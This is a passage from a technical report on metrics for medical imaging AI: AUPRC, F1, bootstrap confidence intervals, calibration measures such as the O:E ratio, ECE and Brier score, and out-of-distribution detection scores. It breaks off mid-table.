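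Choosing models by AUPRC can also harm groups in which the disease is rarer. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly kept the best of several random reorderings of the patients. Selecting by AUPRC lowered the AUROC in the 1% group, whereas selecting by AUROC raised it in both groups. On real data the effect was milder, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences.

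The top-ranked model can change with the measure. On a leaderboard for the chest X-ray competition, printed in *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* (2026), the entry with the highest mean AUROC (0.920) ranked ninth on average precision. The top-ranked model can also change with prevalence. In the Barrett's competition, one team had the highest AUPRC on the full test set and another did at a class ratio of 100 to 1.

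Overall, the critics of AUPRC have the better case. AUROC is a cleaner measure of discrimination, and reporting PPV at the fixed threshold and the prevalence expected in the clinic addresses the worry about false alarms better than AUPRC does. Average precision is still useful for comparing models on the same patients when only the highest-ranked patients will get attention.

### Why not F1?

F1 combines PPV and sensitivity into one number. With TP for sick patients flagged, FP for healthy patients flagged and FN for sick patients missed, it is:

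F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed case. A hospital with a 10% threshold accepts up to nine false alarms for each correct one, so it considers a missed case worse than a false alarm. F1 can therefore penalise a model for making the trade-off the hospital wants. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the ovarian model's probabilities, its F1 at the 10% threshold got worse.

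F1 also ignores true negatives, so its value depends on which outcome counts as positive. In the example with 5% prevalence, F1 is 55.7%, but the same predictions give 97.1% if "healthy" is the positive outcome. Of the 32 measures that Van Calster and colleagues examined, F1 was the only one that failed both of their tests. A model with incorrect probabilities can have a higher F1 than one with the correct probabilities, and F1 neither measures purely statistical performance nor properly weighs the harm of each kind of error.

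### How certain is the result?

A different sample of patients would have given a different AUROC, and the bootstrap estimates how much it would vary. A computer draws 894 patients at random from a test set of 894, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then calculates the AUROC and repeats the process, typically 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. The ovarian model had an AUROC of 0.91, with an interval of 0.89 to 0.93.

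The computer should draw patients and include all the images from each patient it draws. Images of the same person resemble each other, so drawing them separately would usually make the interval too narrow. The Barrett's competition drew images separately and kept every normal image in every sample, so its intervals probably understate the uncertainty. Even so, the winner came first in only 60% of the samples.

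The bootstrap can also fail in small test sets. If a model ranks every pair correctly, every resample gives an AUROC of exactly 1, and the interval has zero width. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, warn that such intervals leave out the uncertainty about patients outside the sample. They tested several interval methods on 24 imaging tasks and found that reliable intervals needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the measure and the task.

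Intervals of this kind do not account for differences between hospitals. Baygin and colleagues note that ten thousand images from three centres provide only three tests of how a model performs at a new centre.

### Averages over several diseases

Many imaging models detect several diseases at once, and researchers often report one average AUROC across them. A macro-average gives each disease equal weight. If a model has an AUROC of 0.95 for five diseases and 0.60 for pneumothorax, the macro-average is a respectable 0.89, even though the model is nearly useless for pneumothorax.

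The average also depends on which categories it includes. The 30 findings in the chest X-ray competition run by Dong and colleagues include "normal", catheters, other support devices and signs of past chest surgery. A model can raise its average by recognising hardware that any radiologist would see. Rafferty and Rajan averaged over six categories, including "no finding". In PadChest, another sixth of their average depended on the handful of pneumothorax images in the test set.

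A micro-averaged AUROC pools the predictions for all diseases into one list, so a model can score higher by assigning higher probabilities to common diseases. A model that gave every patient the same probabilities, high for common diseases and low for rare ones, would score above 0.5 without using the X-ray. Evaluators should therefore report the AUROC for each disease separately, with its number of cases and confidence interval.

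### What a good AUROC does not prove

According to Van Calster and colleagues, no AUROC is high enough by itself to show that a model is useful, because usefulness also depends on the harm done by each kind of error. Measures such as net benefit account for this harm.

A model with a good AUROC on one dataset may rank patients less well on another. One team in the Barrett's competition had an average AUROC of 0.946 in cross-validation on the training images, but 0.771 on a separate development set.

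A high AUROC also doesn't show that the model finds disease early. In the same competition, every team's model detected the more advanced lesions, but most did poorly on very subtle ones. A pair with an obvious cancer counts as much towards the AUROC as a pair with a cancer that an endoscopist might miss, so a model can score well and still add little to what the clinician already sees.

Finally, a good AUROC is no evidence of good calibration.

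## Measuring calibration

ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model with an AUROC of 0.91, ranked women well by their risk of cancer but underestimated that risk. The model was developed on data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. Its external validation covered 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 (49%) had a malignant tumour. Van Calster and colleagues use this validation to illustrate four increasingly strict levels of calibration: mean, weak, moderate and strong.

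### Mean calibration

A model has mean calibration if its average predicted probability equals the proportion of patients who have the disease. The simplest measure is the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio, which is the number of patients with the disease divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities. A ratio above 1 means the probabilities are too low on average, and a ratio below 1 means they are too high.

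ADNEX had an observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio of 1.23 (95% CI 1.17 to 1.29). Its predicted probabilities added up to about 353 malignant tumours, but 434 tumours were malignant. A hospital that planned its cancer surgery from these probabilities would have prepared for about 80 too few patients.

The calibration intercept measures the same error on the logit scale. It is the number a that makes the corrected probabilities add up to the observed number of cases:

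corrected logit = a + predicted logit

The ideal intercept is 0, and a positive intercept means the predictions are too low. ADNEX's intercept was 0.81 (0.62 to 1.01). Adding 0.81 to a logit multiplies the odds by e^0.81, or about 2.25. If every woman needed the same correction, a predicted risk of 10% would mean a true risk of about 20%, and a predicted 50% would mean 69%. A surgeon using the recommended 10% threshold would then choose conservative surgery for some women whose true risk is nearly 20%.

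Mean calibration is a lenient test because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a risk of 10% and another 100 a risk of 50%, and 20 of the first group and 40 of the second have the disease. The predicted risks add up to 60 cases, which matches the number observed, so the O:E ratio is the ideal 1, although the predictions are too low for the first group and too high for the second.

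### Weak calibration

Weak calibration requires the right spread as well as the right average. The calibration slope measures the spread. It is the number b in a slightly longer formula, which evaluators fit to the test patients by logistic regression:

corrected logit = a + b × predicted logit

Here a is fitted together with b, so it usually differs from the calibration intercept above. A slope of 1 means the spread of the predicted risks is right. With a slope of 0.5 and a equal to 0, patients with a predicted risk of 10% would have an actual risk of 25%, and those with a predicted risk of 90% would have an actual risk of 75%.

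ADNEX's slope was 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05), so the spread of its predicted risks was about right, and surgeons can roughly trust its comparisons between women. If it puts one woman's odds of cancer at ten times another's, the slope implies that they are about 8.5 times as high. But the slope does not show that the risks were too low overall, so Van Calster and colleagues recommend checking it together with the intercept or the O:E ratio.

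A properly developed model usually has an observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio near 1 on held-out patients from the source hospital. For these patients, the calibration slope is mainly useful for detecting overfitting, which makes predictions too extreme.

### Moderate calibration

A model has moderate calibration, which is what most people mean by calibration, if its predictions match the observed frequencies at every level of risk. A calibration plot, also called a reliability diagram, shows this by plotting observed against predicted frequency. The curve of a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. Where the curve lies above the diagonal, the model underestimates risk.

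One way to draw a calibration plot is to sort the patients by predicted risk, divide them into five or ten groups of equal size, and plot one point per group. The plot then depends on where the groups begin and end, and patients with very different predictions can share a group. Another way is to fit a smooth curve to the individual patients' predictions and outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues prefer the smooth curve and recommend showing its confidence interval.

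ADNEX's curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal, so the model underestimated risk for women at nearly every level of risk. Surgeons do not all use the 10% threshold. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%, and the predictions were too low across that range.

Some studies replace the plot with the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which checks whether the groups differ from the diagonal by more than chance would explain. Van Calster and colleagues call the test outdated. A badly calibrated model can pass if the sample is small, and a nearly perfect one can fail if the sample is very large. The result also doesn't show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low.

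### Strong calibration

A model with strong calibration gives the right risk for every combination of patient characteristics it uses. No real model achieves this, and no test set is large enough to check it. Evaluators can instead draw separate calibration plots for important subgroups, as Van Calster and colleagues did for ADNEX by menopausal status.

Suppose a model gives each of 200 women a 20% risk of cancer. Of these women, 100 are premenopausal, 10 of whom have cancer, and 100 are postmenopausal, 30 of whom have cancer. The calibration plot for all 200 women shows an observed frequency of 20%, which matches the prediction. But the model predicts twice the observed frequency for the premenopausal women and understates it for the postmenopausal women, so a surgeon with a 15% threshold would make the wrong choice for the premenopausal group.

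Evaluators should choose the subgroups before seeing the results, and each subgroup needs enough patients for its own calibration curve. For an imaging model, an obvious choice is to group patients by scanner. A combined plot for all the mammography machines in Scotland could have looked acceptable if errors on the old and new software had cancelled out.

### What recalibration changed

Van Calster and colleagues then recalibrated ADNEX by fitting a and b in the formula to data from the 894 women and replacing each prediction with the corrected one. This improved some measures and worsened others.

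| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| O:E ratio | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Calibration slope | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Sensitivity at 10% | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| Negative predictive value at 10% | 93.7% | 96.5% |
| Specificity at 10% | 64.3% | 41.5% |
| Positive predictive value at 10% | 71.6% | 61.4% |
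| Accuracy at 10% | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| F1 at 10% | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.443 | 0.444 |

The fitting method guarantees a perfect ratio, intercept and slope on the women used for the fit, so only testing the correction on new patients could show whether it holds. The correction kept the women in the same order, so the AUROC did not change.

The fall in accuracy does not mean that recalibration made the model worse. The published rates imply that 118 women moved from below the 10% threshold to above it, of whom 13 (11%) had cancer and 105 did not. Because that rate is just over the threshold, advanced surgery was the right choice for this group by the surgeons' standard. Accuracy fell because it counts an unnecessary advanced operation and a missed cancer as equally bad, and recalibration added 105 of the former while avoiding 13 of the latter. Net benefit, which counts a missed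 cancer as nine times worse, rose, but only slightly, because these women's risk was so close to the threshold that the two kinds of surgery were almost equally justified.

### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning papers often summarise a calibration plot in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, an evaluator divides the patients into groups, or bins, by predicted probability, and averages the gaps between prediction and outcome:

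ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |o_k − p_k|

Here n_k is the number of patients in bin k, N is the total number of patients, o_k is the observed frequency of the disease in the bin, and p_k is the average predicted probability in the bin. The vertical bars denote the absolute value of the gap. An invented example with 1,000 patients shows the calculation.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Average prediction | Patients with disease | Observed frequency | Gap (points) | Contribution (points) |
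|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 500 | 4% | 30 | 6% | 2 | 1.0 |
| 10–30% | 300 | 20% | 75 | 25% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 30–50% | 150 | 40% | 54 | 36% | 4 | 0.6 |
| 50–100% | 50 | 80% | 30 | 60% | 20 | 1.0 |

The contributions add up to 4.1 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.041. Only 50 patients are in the group with the highest predicted probability of illness, so the ECE does little to show that the model's predictions for them are 20 points too high.

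ADNEX's ECE of 0.091 means an average gap of about 9 percentage points between predicted risk and observed frequency. Its average prediction was also 9 points below the observed frequency, so nearly all of the ECE came from the general underestimation that the O:E ratio also shows.

Papers do not always use the same formula for ECE. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) weights each bin by its width instead of its number of patients. For the table above, that formula gives 12 points because the sparse top bin covers half the scale. Comparing two ECEs requires knowing which formula and bins produced each one.

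### Bins can hide errors

Merging the two middle bins in the table gives 450 patients with an average prediction of 26.7% and an observed frequency of 28.7%. The average prediction was too low in one of these bins and too high in the other, so the errors partly cancel and the ECE falls from 0.041 to 0.029. With a single bin for all patients, it falls to 0.009, even though the predictions and outcomes are the same in all three calculations.

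Opposite errors within a bin can cancel completely. If half the patients in a bin have a predicted risk of 10% and a true risk of 30%, and the other half have the reverse, the bin contributes nothing to the ECE, even though the model ranks the two halves in the wrong order. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) also warns about this cancellation.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues object that the choice of bins is fairly arbitrary and lets analysts "fudge results", deliberately or not. Evaluators can prevent this by choosing the bins before they see the outcomes, but those bins may still be unsuitable. Using more bins leaves fewer cases in each, which makes the estimates noisier.

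### Small samples inflate ECE

A perfectly calibrated model almost always has an ECE above zero, because chance alone produces gaps between predicted and observed frequencies, and the ECE counts every gap as an error. Suppose a model correctly gives all ten patients in a bin a 20% risk. On average two of them should have the disease, but there may be none or four. The average gap is nearly 10 percentage points. With 100 patients in the bin it is about 3 points, and with 1,000 it is about 1.

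A larger dataset makes the ECE more accurate only if the number of patients in each bin also grows. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that if an evaluator adds narrower bins as the dataset grows, so that the number of patients in each stays limited, the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model does not shrink to zero. Wider bins reduce this false error but can hide real errors.

The recalibrated ADNEX model shows the inflation in real data. Its ECE was 0.017, below its 95% bootstrap interval of 0.019 to 0.050. A bootstrap sample repeats some women and omits others, which adds random variation to every bin and raises the ECE. Smaller test sets also have more random variation, so a model can have a lower ECE than an equally well calibrated one just because its test set was larger.

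### ECE has no direction

ADNEX underestimated risk by 9 points on average. A model that underestimated every risk by 9 points would have the same ECE as one that overestimated every risk by 9 points, but the first would lead to too few advanced operations and the second to too many.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the calibration error into overconfidence and underconfidence. It defines a model as overconfident if the probability the model gives its favoured answer is higher than the chance that the answer is right. In the table, overconfidence accounts for 3.5 of the 4.1 points of calibration error, and underconfidence for the other 0.6.

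Measuring overconfidence is useful, but an overconfident model can still underestimate disease risk. The 300 patients with an average predicted risk of 20% had an observed risk of 25%. The model gave them an average 80% probability of being healthy, but only 75% were, so it was overconfident and underestimated their risk. A clinician who took "overconfident" to mean that the predicted risks were too high would lower them, although they are already too low. The calibration plot avoids this confusion because it shows disease risk directly.

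### Confidence in the answer or risk of disease

Much of the imaging literature calculates ECE on the model's confidence in its most likely answer rather than on the probability of disease. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses this common definition, called top-label calibration, which compares that confidence with how often the answer is right. If a model gives a patient a 10% probability of pneumothorax, its top label is "no pneumothorax" and its confidence is 90%.

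Top-label ECE can miss a serious underestimation of risk. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 10% risk of disease and another 100 a 90% risk. In the first group, 20 have the disease, so the prediction "healthy" is right for 80. In the second group, all 100 have it, so the prediction "sick" is always right. The model's confidence is 90% for all 200 patients and it is right for 180 of them, also 90%, so the top-label ECE is 0. But the model underestimated the risk by 10 percentage points in both groups, so the ECE on the disease probability is 0.10. The O:E ratio is 1.2, close to that of ADNEX.

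Top-label calibration leaves out even more when there are more than two possible diagnoses. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient with chest discomfort. The model gives a 52% probability to a stomach or gullet problem, the most likely diagnosis, and 4% to aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Humpherys and Jones assume that a dissection kills or causes cardiac arrest within 30 days in half of cases. Among 1,000 patients with this output, about 56 would die or have a cardiac arrest, 20 of them because of a dissection.

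If dissection is actually twice as common in these patients, at 8%, and muscle pain is correspondingly rarer, the 52% is still correct. Top-label calibration is therefore unaffected, but deaths and cardiac arrests rise from about 56 to about 76. For this reason, an evaluation should measure calibration separately for each disease, using the probabilities that clinicians will act on.

### Newer estimators

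Researchers have proposed several ways to measure calibration error without bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a proof that, without further assumptions, no estimator can be accurate for every possible model and population, however many patients there are. This is because the true risk could jump up and down between neighbouring predictions. In practice, the risk usually changes smoothly, and the new methods use this smoothness.

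Chatterjee and Barber's measure, rankECE, sorts the patients by predicted risk. Each patient's error is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. The method multiplies the errors of each pair of neighbours in the sorted list, adds up the products and divides by the number of patients. If the model is well calibrated, one patient's error does not predict the next patient's, and the products average out to zero. If two neighbours both have a predicted risk of 20% but a true risk of 50%, each error averages 0.3 and their product averages 0.09.

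The result estimates the squared calibration error. Its square root, here 0.3 or 30 percentage points, is easier to interpret. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, so it avoids the inflation that affects binned ECE, but it can be too low if the true risk changes abruptly between neighbours.

V-ECE, the method of Berta and colleagues, relies on the fact that recalibration can only help a model that is miscalibrated. It fits a correction on four-fifths of the test patients, measures the improvement on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every patient has been held out once. A purpose-built scoring rule converts the improvement into an estimate of the calibration error. Because no correction is perfect, the estimate tends to be too low.

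Berta and colleagues compared estimators of calibration error on cases where the true error was known. To create these cases, they took the predictions of 176 two-class models, fitted a realistic relation between prediction and outcome for each model, and drew new outcomes from that relation. Most estimators that used the same cases for fitting and checking overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the tests. V-ECE and its variants overestimated it in 13% to 34%, and V-ECE's estimate was typically 84% of the true error.

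For an ordinary disease classifier, the advantage is smaller than this suggests. On the usual calibration error, V-ECE was statistically tied with plain ECE using 15 equal-size bins. The models were also mostly well calibrated and used tabular data rather than images. The main benefit of V-ECE is knowing the likely direction of its error. A high V-ECE is good evidence that a model is miscalibrated, but a low one is only weak evidence that it is well calibrated.

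Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues instead add up the errors in order of predicted risk, from lowest to highest. For the 1,000 patients in the table, the running total reaches 25 more cases than expected at a predicted risk of 30%, then falls to 9 by the end. The range of this running total, divided by the number of patients, is at least 0.025. By their formula, this value would average about 0.017 for a perfectly calibrated model with similar predictions. Some of the apparent miscalibration in the table could therefore be due to chance, which the ECE of 0.041 does not show.

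These measures are useful for comparing many models automatically. For a single model at a single hospital, a smooth calibration plot with a confidence interval, the O:E ratio and the slope give a clinician more information to act on. If a study also reports ECE, it should state which probability and bins it used and how many patients were in each bin.

### Proper scores

A score for probabilities is proper if, on average, no prediction scores better than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other prediction scores worse. This prevents a model from improving its score by reporting a risk other than its best estimate.

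The best-known strictly proper score in medicine is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the predicted probability for patient i, and y_i is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Lower is better. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, works out what to expect for one patient with a true risk q and a predicted risk p. The expected score can be written as:

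q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

If a patient's true risk is p and the model predicts q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term does not depend on the model, and the second is zero only when the prediction equals the true risk, so the score is strictly proper. For a patient with a true risk of 20%, a prediction of 20% has an expected score of 0.16, and predictions of 10% or 30% both have 0.17.

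The mean absolute error, which does not square the errors as the Brier score does, is not a proper scoring rule. For a patient whose true risk is 20%, a prediction of 20% has an expected absolute error of 0.32, while a prediction of 0% has an expected error of only 0.20. Developers who chose models by this measure would favour those that predict 0% for every patient with a risk below 50%.

Log loss, the measure that most classifiers minimise during training, is also strictly proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, and it penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. For a patient who has the disease, the log loss is 4.6 if the predicted risk was 1% and 6.9 if it was 0.1%. The Brier score is almost the same in both cases, at 0.98 and 0.998.

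### What the Brier score combines

The Brier score for a group of patients splits into two parts, as Berta and colleagues explain for proper scores in general. Let c be the actual frequency of disease among patients who receive the prediction p. Then:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of c(1 − c)

The first part is the squared calibration error. The second, called refinement, is small when the model separates patients into groups in which almost everyone or almost no one has the disease. Refinement is therefore closer to discrimination than to calibration.

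Three models for the same 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are sick, show how the parts combine. The first gives every patient a risk of 10%. The second gives 100 patients a risk of 64% and the other 900 a risk of 4%, and both figures match the proportion of patients in the group who are sick. The third uses the same two groups but adds 10 percentage points to every prediction, giving 74% and 14%.

| Predictions | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
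|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for everyone | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4% or 64% | 0 | 0.0576 | 0.0576 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 14% or 74% | 0.0100 | 0.0576 | 0.0676 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

As Humpherys and Jones point out, a model that predicts the outcome's prevalence for every patient is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which patient to treat. It reaches the best possible ECE of 0 even when the patients' data would support much better estimates. This suggests that ECE is not strictly proper, although Van Calster and colleagues list it among the strictly proper measures.

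The last model predicts 200 cases, twice the actual number. It still has a better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated constant, because an error of 10 percentage points, once squared, adds only 0.01 to the score. If a study reported only the Brier score of 0.068, readers could not tell that the model overpredicts.

Hoessly found the same in simulations based on an American health survey in which 7% of people had osteoporosis. With 1,000 people, a model that predicted everyone's true risk had a typical Brier score of 0.054, and 95% of its scores were between 0.045 and 0.065. For a model that added 10 percentage points to every risk, the typical score was 0.064 and the range was 0.057 to 0.073, so a score of 0.06 could easily have come from either model.

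The score also depends on how common the condition is. In the same survey, 26.3% of people smoked, and a model that knew each person's true probability of smoking had a typical Brier score of 0.168, far worse than the flawed osteoporosis model. One common adjustment is the scaled Brier score, which compares the model with a constant prediction of the prevalence:

scaled Brier score = 1 − Brier score / (prevalence × (1 − prevalence))

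A scaled Brier score of 0 means the model does no better than a constant prediction, and 1 means its predictions are perfect. Recalibration raised ADNEX's scaled score from 0.47 to 0.53. Hoessly warns that scores from different datasets are hard to compare even at equal prevalence, because patients' true risks may vary more in one dataset than in another. The Brier score is most useful for comparing models on the same patients.

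### A Brier score presented as calibration

Raikhelkar, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction*, trained a model to find weak hearts on CT scans that patients had for other reasons. The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, and they counted anything below 50% as abnormal. The training scans came from Columbia University's hospital in New York. The external test used 8,110 scans from Weill Cornell, another centre in the city, each paired with a heart ultrasound that supplied the correct answer.

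The study's numerical measure of calibration was the Brier score, which was 0.1096 on held-back scans from Columbia and 0.1170 at Weill Cornell. The researchers concluded that calibration had remained "stable".

A lower Brier score is not by itself evidence of good calibration. At Weill Cornell, 1,415 of the scans, or 17.4%, belonged to patients with an abnormal ejection fraction. A model that ignored the scans and gave everyone a 17.4% risk would have had a Brier score of about 0.144. The CT model's score of 0.117 is better, so its predictions contain information about ejection fraction. But the constant prediction would be perfectly calibrated despite its worse score.

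A change in calibration might not be visible in the Brier score either. If otherwise well-calibrated predictions became 5 percentage points too high for everyone at the new hospital, the average predicted risk would be 22.4%, while 17.4% of scans would be abnormal, giving an O:E ratio of 0.78. The Brier score would rise by only 0.0025. When the researchers trained the same model five times from different random starting points, the external score had a standard deviation of 0.0022, which is almost as large.

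Roschewitz and colleagues describe the Brier score as measuring "total calibration", which could encourage the same misreading. They are right that the score accounts for every class, not just the top label, but it also measures refinement.

The calibration curves in the CT study are better evidence. They compare average predictions with observed frequencies in groups of scans with similar predictions, and Raikhelkar and colleagues describe good agreement in all four test groups, including Weill Cornell's. The O:E ratio and calibration slope at each hospital would quantify that agreement.

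## Measuring out-of-distribution detection

A calibration curve describes a model's performance on patients like those in the test set, so it can't be used to detect a knee X-ray sent to a chest model or a mole covered by a surgeon's ink. To evaluate an OOD detector, researchers need its scores for ordinary images and for the kinds of OOD image they specified in advance. They don't need diagnoses, because the detector only has to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

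Many detectors work with an already trained classifier, so a hospital can add one without changing the classifier's predictions. These detectors calculate their scores from either the classifier's outputs or the values it computes just before them.

### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The simplest score uses the highest class probability. A network that chooses between several diagnoses computes a logit f_i for each one and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax formula:

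p_i = e^(f_i) / Σ_j e^(f_j)

OOD score = 1 − highest p_i

If three diagnoses have logits of 4, 1 and 0, the first gets a probability of 94% and the OOD score is 0.06. If all three logits are equal, each diagnosis gets 33% and the score is 0.67.

This score can't distinguish an unfamiliar image from a difficult one. An ordinary chest X-ray with a very small pneumothorax might get a probability of 50%, which by this measure is the strongest sign of an unfamiliar image that a model for one disease can give.

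The softmax formula also discards the overall size of the logits. Logits of 1, −2 and −3 give the same three probabilities as 4, 1 and 0, because only the differences between them matter. The energy score keeps this information:

energy = −T × log Σ_j e^(f_j / T)

T is a fixed number, often 1. The energy is −4.07 for the larger logits and −1.07 for the smaller ones. A higher energy means a more unfamiliar image, so the image with the smaller logits counts as more unfamiliar, even though both images have the same probabilities.

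### Why a network can be confident about an unfamiliar image

Softmax probabilities always add up to 1 across the diagnoses, so the network cannot assign any probability to "none of these". Its confidence also depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between two diagnoses, and an image far from that boundary can also be far from all the training data. For example, a model with a single feature x and a logit of 3x, trained on images with x between −1 and 1, gives a 95% probability of disease at x = 1. At x = 4, well outside the training range, it gives 99.999%.

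Gutbrod and colleagues found this kind of confidence in a network that identifies instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. Its "grasper" predictions had an average probability of 79% on familiar images and 94% on images of robotic instruments it had never been trained to recognise, taken from kidney operations on pigs. The features of the robotic instruments mostly lay close to those of the graspers, and the researchers suspect that the network tends to label any instrument that fits no other class as a grasper.

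The confidence is sometimes justified. The same network gave "no instrument" a high probability on images of bowel polyps. Only ten of those 1,000 images contain an instrument, so the answer was nearly always right, even though nobody would use the network on such images.

### Scores from internal features

The last hidden layer of a network describes each image by a list of numbers called features, from which the final layer calculates the logits. Feature-based detectors compare this list with the lists for the training images. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image is from the training average, taking into account how the features normally vary:

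distance² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the image's list of features, μ is the average list for the training images, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together.

The formula works for any list of numbers, so two blood pressure readings can illustrate it. Suppose the upper and lower readings have a correlation of 0.8 in the training data. A patient whose readings are both two standard deviations above average has a squared distance of 4.4. If the upper reading is two standard deviations above average and the lower is two below, the squared distance is 40. Each reading is equally unusual on its own in both patients, but the second combination almost never occurs.

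*CLASP* uses one average for all its training images, while the older version that Gutbrod and colleagues tested uses a separate average for each diagnosis. A variant of that older version combines distances from many layers of the network.

The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the training data. It is the distance between the new image's features and those of its k-th closest training image, say the tenth. If the training images form two separate clusters, an image halfway between them may be near the overall average but far from every training image. Its nearest-neighbour score would be high, while its Mahalanobis distance from a single average could be low.

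### Setting the limit

A hospital can set the limit using ordinary images alone:

1. Run the frozen model on validation images that played no part in training.
2. Sort these images by OOD score.
3. Set the limit at the score that 95% of them do not exceed.

With 400 validation images, the limit is the 380th lowest score. A limit set on training images would be too strict, because the network has been fitted to them. With the nearest-neighbour score, each training image would also be its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero.

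Small validation sets make the limit unreliable. With images from 100 different patients, a limit set to accept 95% of ordinary images could easily accept from 89% to 98% of future ones. With 1,000 patients, the range narrows to between 93.5% and 96%. These ranges assume that future patients resemble the validation patients.

The limit fixes only the rate of false alarms. Finding out how many OOD images it catches takes a separate test with OOD images.

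### Detection AUROC and the precision-recall curves

The detection AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution (OOD) input gets a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen in-distribution input. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate OOD inputs as more familiar than in-distribution ones.

| OOD score | In-distribution images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 20 | 5 |
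| 1 to 2 | 40 | 3 |
| 2 to 3 | 25 | 2 |
| 3 to 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Above 4 | 5 | 85 |

If pairs in the same row count as ties, the detection AUROC is 0.91.

Many studies also report the area under two precision-recall curves. AUPR-OUT treats OOD inputs as the positive class, so its precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD. AUPR-IN treats in-distribution inputs as positive, so its precision is the share of accepted inputs that are in-distribution. Both depend on the ratio of OOD to in-distribution images in the test. With a limit of 4, the detector in the table flags 90 images, of which 85 (94%) are OOD. With ten times as many in-distribution images, it would flag 135, and only 63% would be OOD.

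On images of one unfamiliar tumour type, Gutbrod and colleagues' best detector had an AUROC of 0.72, an AUPR-OUT of 0.97 and an AUPR-IN of 0.13. About 95% of the images in that comparison were OOD, so random scores would have had an AUPR-OUT of about 0.95. In a clinic, where nearly all images are in-distribution, the imbalance would be reversed. The researchers combine AUPR-OUT and AUPR-IN into a harmonic mean so that a high value in one does not hide a low value in the other, but the result still depends on the proportion of OOD images.

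### Two meanings of FPR95

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. Its meaning depends on which class counts as positive, and researchers disagree about that.

If in-distribution images are the positive class, the limit is set so that 95% of them pass, and FPR95 is the share of OOD images that also pass. In the invented test, the limit is 4 and 15 of the 100 OOD images pass, so FPR95 is 15%.

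If OOD images are the positive class, FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged as OOD when the threshold is set to flag 95% of OOD images. Here that threshold is 1, and it flags 80 of the 100 in-distribution images, so FPR95 is 80%.

The scores and the AUROC are the same in both calculations. The FPR95 values differ so much because ten of the OOD images have scores below 3, like most ordinary images. Under the first definition, these ten images add 10 points to FPR95. Under the second, the limit has to drop until half of them exceed it, and by then most ordinary images exceed it too. With either definition, lower is better and random scores give 95%.

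*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) and *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) use the first definition. *CLASP* treats OOD as the positive class, which implies the second. The detectors library labels in-distribution inputs as positive, while the pytorch-ood library labels OOD inputs as positive (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*).

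A paper's description may not make clear which definition it used. Gutbrod and colleagues write that they measure the false positive rate when "95 % of the ID data is correctly classified", where ID means in-distribution. That sounds like the first definition, but their published figures appear to follow the second, the share of ordinary images flagged. The tumour benchmark has 251 in-distribution test images, whereas its OOD sets vary in size and mostly contain thousands. Its published values include 3.59%, 84.06% and 86.85%, which are 9, 211 and 218 out of 251. Likewise, the surgery benchmark has 427 in-distribution test images, and its values are multiples of 1/427.

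The first definition is more useful to a hospital because it matches a limit the hospital can set. The second requires a limit based on OOD images, which the hospital doesn't have in advance. This report uses the first definition unless stated otherwise. A study that reports FPR95 should state whether its limit accepts 95% of in-distribution images or flags 95% of OOD images.

### How many flags are right?

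Suppose a hospital processes 10,000 images, of which 100 are OOD. The limit accepts 95% of the in-distribution images and flags 60 of the 100 OOD images.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| In-distribution | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
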